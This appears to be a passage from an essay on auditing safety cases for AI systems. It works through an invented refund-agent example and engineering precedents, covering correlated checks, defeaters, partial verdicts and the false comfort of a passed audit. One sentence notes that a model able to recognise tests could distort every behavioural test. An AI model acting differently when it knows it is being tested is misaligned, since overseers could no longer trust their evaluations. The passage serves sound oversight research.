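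For the refund agent, an automated checker that reads the same chat transcripts as the staff would add little, because a convincing lie would fool both. Comparing refunds with the courier's records would add much more. Suppose the staff's recheck leaves a 5% doubt and the second check a 10% doubt, but 3 percentage points of each come from a cause that would defeat both. The combined doubt is then about 3.1%, and improving either check cannot bring it below 3% unless the improvement also addresses the shared cause. In an AI safety case, a model's ability to recognise tests could be such a shared cause, because it would distort every behavioural test.

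The most useful second argument covers the case where the first one is wrong. Ord and colleagues praise Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any such black hole would quickly decay. They then argued that one that did not would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. Finally, they showed that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

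The second argument, based on the courier's records, reduces the chance that the retailer is wrong about the error rate, while the second safeguard, the £100 cap, reduces the harm if it is wrong. Auditors should credit each for its own effect and check that no single fault would disable both.

### Refuting and confirming

One sound defeater can justify refusing a safety case, but no number of passed checks can prove that the system is safe. For example, a single £140 refund disproves a retailer's claim that no refund exceeds £100, while a thousand refunds within that limit only make the claim more likely to be true.

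Because the developer has to persuade the reader, a defeater only has to identify a serious gap in the evidence, not show that the system is dangerous. The reader can refuse the case until the developer fills the gap.

Refusals can also be mistaken. In the invented population of 1,000 safety cases, auditors reject 250, of which 180 are flawed and 70 are sound. A rejection therefore raises the chance of a serious flaw from 30% to only 72%. Auditors should examine a defeater as carefully as the claim it attacks, and give the author a chance to answer it. But a mistaken refusal usually means some delay and extra work for the developer, and it may be much easier to put right than a mistaken approval.

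Passing more checks eventually stops making a safety case more credible, because some flaws are of a kind that nobody looks for. If 100 of the 300 flawed safety cases had such a flaw, auditors who caught the other 200 and passed all 700 sound cases would still pass 100 seriously flawed ones, or one in eight of the 800 cases they passed. They would need a new kind of check to catch any of those 100.

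### What the verdict supports

Despite these limits, a partial verdict can establish several useful things:

| What an auditor can establish | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The reasoning is coherent | If the three claims are true, wrong payments stay below £10,000 |
| The evidence is real | The payment software rejected a £101 refund while the auditor watched |
| A narrower claim holds | The case covers customers who use the web form, but not those who telephone |
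| One part is weakest | The error rate depends on a sample, while the cap depends on a hard limit |
| There are grounds to refuse or add conditions | A clerk should keep checking refunds until staff have tested a larger sample |

The decision may need only the narrower claim. The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, wanted its computerised protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. Reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted this weaker claim, though extensive testing supported it only after the plant had its licence.

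Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement" that sets out their understanding of the system and its problems, their assessment of the safety case, and their decision on deployment. This format suits a partial verdict because readers can see which weaknesses the evaluators knew about when they decided. Without it, a developer could quote the word "credible" and leave out the conditions.

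An auditor cannot establish that there are no hazards beyond those that people looked for. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions in one form of lithium that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Checking their calculations within that model would not have exposed the omission. Hawkins and colleagues call gaps in the evidence "blind spots" and advise authors to ask how likely it is that filling each gap would uncover evidence against the claim, but authors can ask this only about gaps that someone has noticed.

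A partial verdict cannot support claims of very low probability. Discovery sampling would require an impossible number of trials, and an argument used in place of those trials may itself be wrong. If a developer calculates a risk of one in ten million, an auditor can truthfully report that the calculation is correct. But the auditor cannot adopt that figure as the risk if there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

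The verdict does not carry over to the next version, which may have new abilities and has no record of safe use. Evidence about shared parts, such as the payment software, can carry over if the auditor confirms that those parts are unchanged. An auditor who has reviewed one version may work faster on the next, but must be careful not to assume that the old weak points are still the only ones.

### The case for acting on partial verdicts

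People who must make decisions about complex systems cannot wait for certainty, so the realistic alternatives to a partial verdict are the developer's own opinion or a decision made with no examination. In the invented population, releasing every system would put 300 systems with flawed safety cases into use, while releasing only those that pass would put 120. Audits can also improve the cases they examine, as when METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its risk reports.

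A partial verdict can also reverse a decision. Suppose the refund agent would save the retailer £20,000 a year if its safety case is sound and cost it £60,000 a year if the case is seriously flawed. Without an audit, the retailer should expect to lose £4,000 a year by deploying the agent (0.7 × £20,000 − 0.3 × £60,000). After a pass, it should expect to gain £7,200 a year (0.84 × £20,000 − 0.16 × £60,000), so it should go ahead.

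By the same calculation, an audit with these detection rates can change the decision only if the loss is between about £8,000 and £105,000. Below that range, the retailer should release the agent even after a failed audit, and above it, the retailer should not release the agent even after a pass. If the loss were £20 million, which is 1,000 times the gain, a pass would justify release only if audits caught about 99.8% of flawed cases.

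This is a serious difficulty for AI models that could cause a catastrophe, because the possible loss is far greater than any one company's gain. Supporters of partial verdicts can reply that developers rarely have to choose between full release and none. A developer can begin with a few users, keep people in control of the riskiest actions, and expand only as the track record grows. Each step reduces the loss if the safety case is flawed, and may bring the decision back into the range where an audit can help.

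### The case that they give false comfort

Critics can argue that a pass often makes people less careful, which can do more harm than the audit does good. Suppose the retailer has a clerk who watches every payment, and a serious flaw would lead to a large loss 5% of the time with the clerk and 50% of the time without. Before the audit, the chance of a flaw is 30%, so the chance of a large loss is 30% × 5%, or 1.5%. The agent passes, and the retailer reassigns the clerk. The chance of a flaw has fallen to 16%, but the chance of a large loss has risen more than fivefold, to 16% × 50%, or 8%, even though the audit was accurate.

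The comfort may also have little basis, because nobody knows the detection rate. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) describes the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare as "so often wrong". He, Bishop and Povyakalo point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant, both approved before their accidents. Experts had spent far more time and money on those systems than anyone has yet spent auditing an AI model.

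Audits may also take money from other safety work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that safety cases probably draw money from other safety activities, and that nobody has shown which use of the money is better. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believed. An audit can approve such a document without adding any knowledge.

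The critics are right that people can misuse a pass, and their point about detection rates is more serious for catastrophic risks. An auditor's findings can be useful despite both objections, because a developer that fixes the flaws an audit finds and keeps its other safeguards will usually be safer than one that had no audit. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by recording how often approved safety cases later prove wrong, and how badly, as Bishop and colleagues suggest. Until such records exist, a pass is a poor reason to remove a safeguard unless the auditors specifically tested the argument for doing without it.
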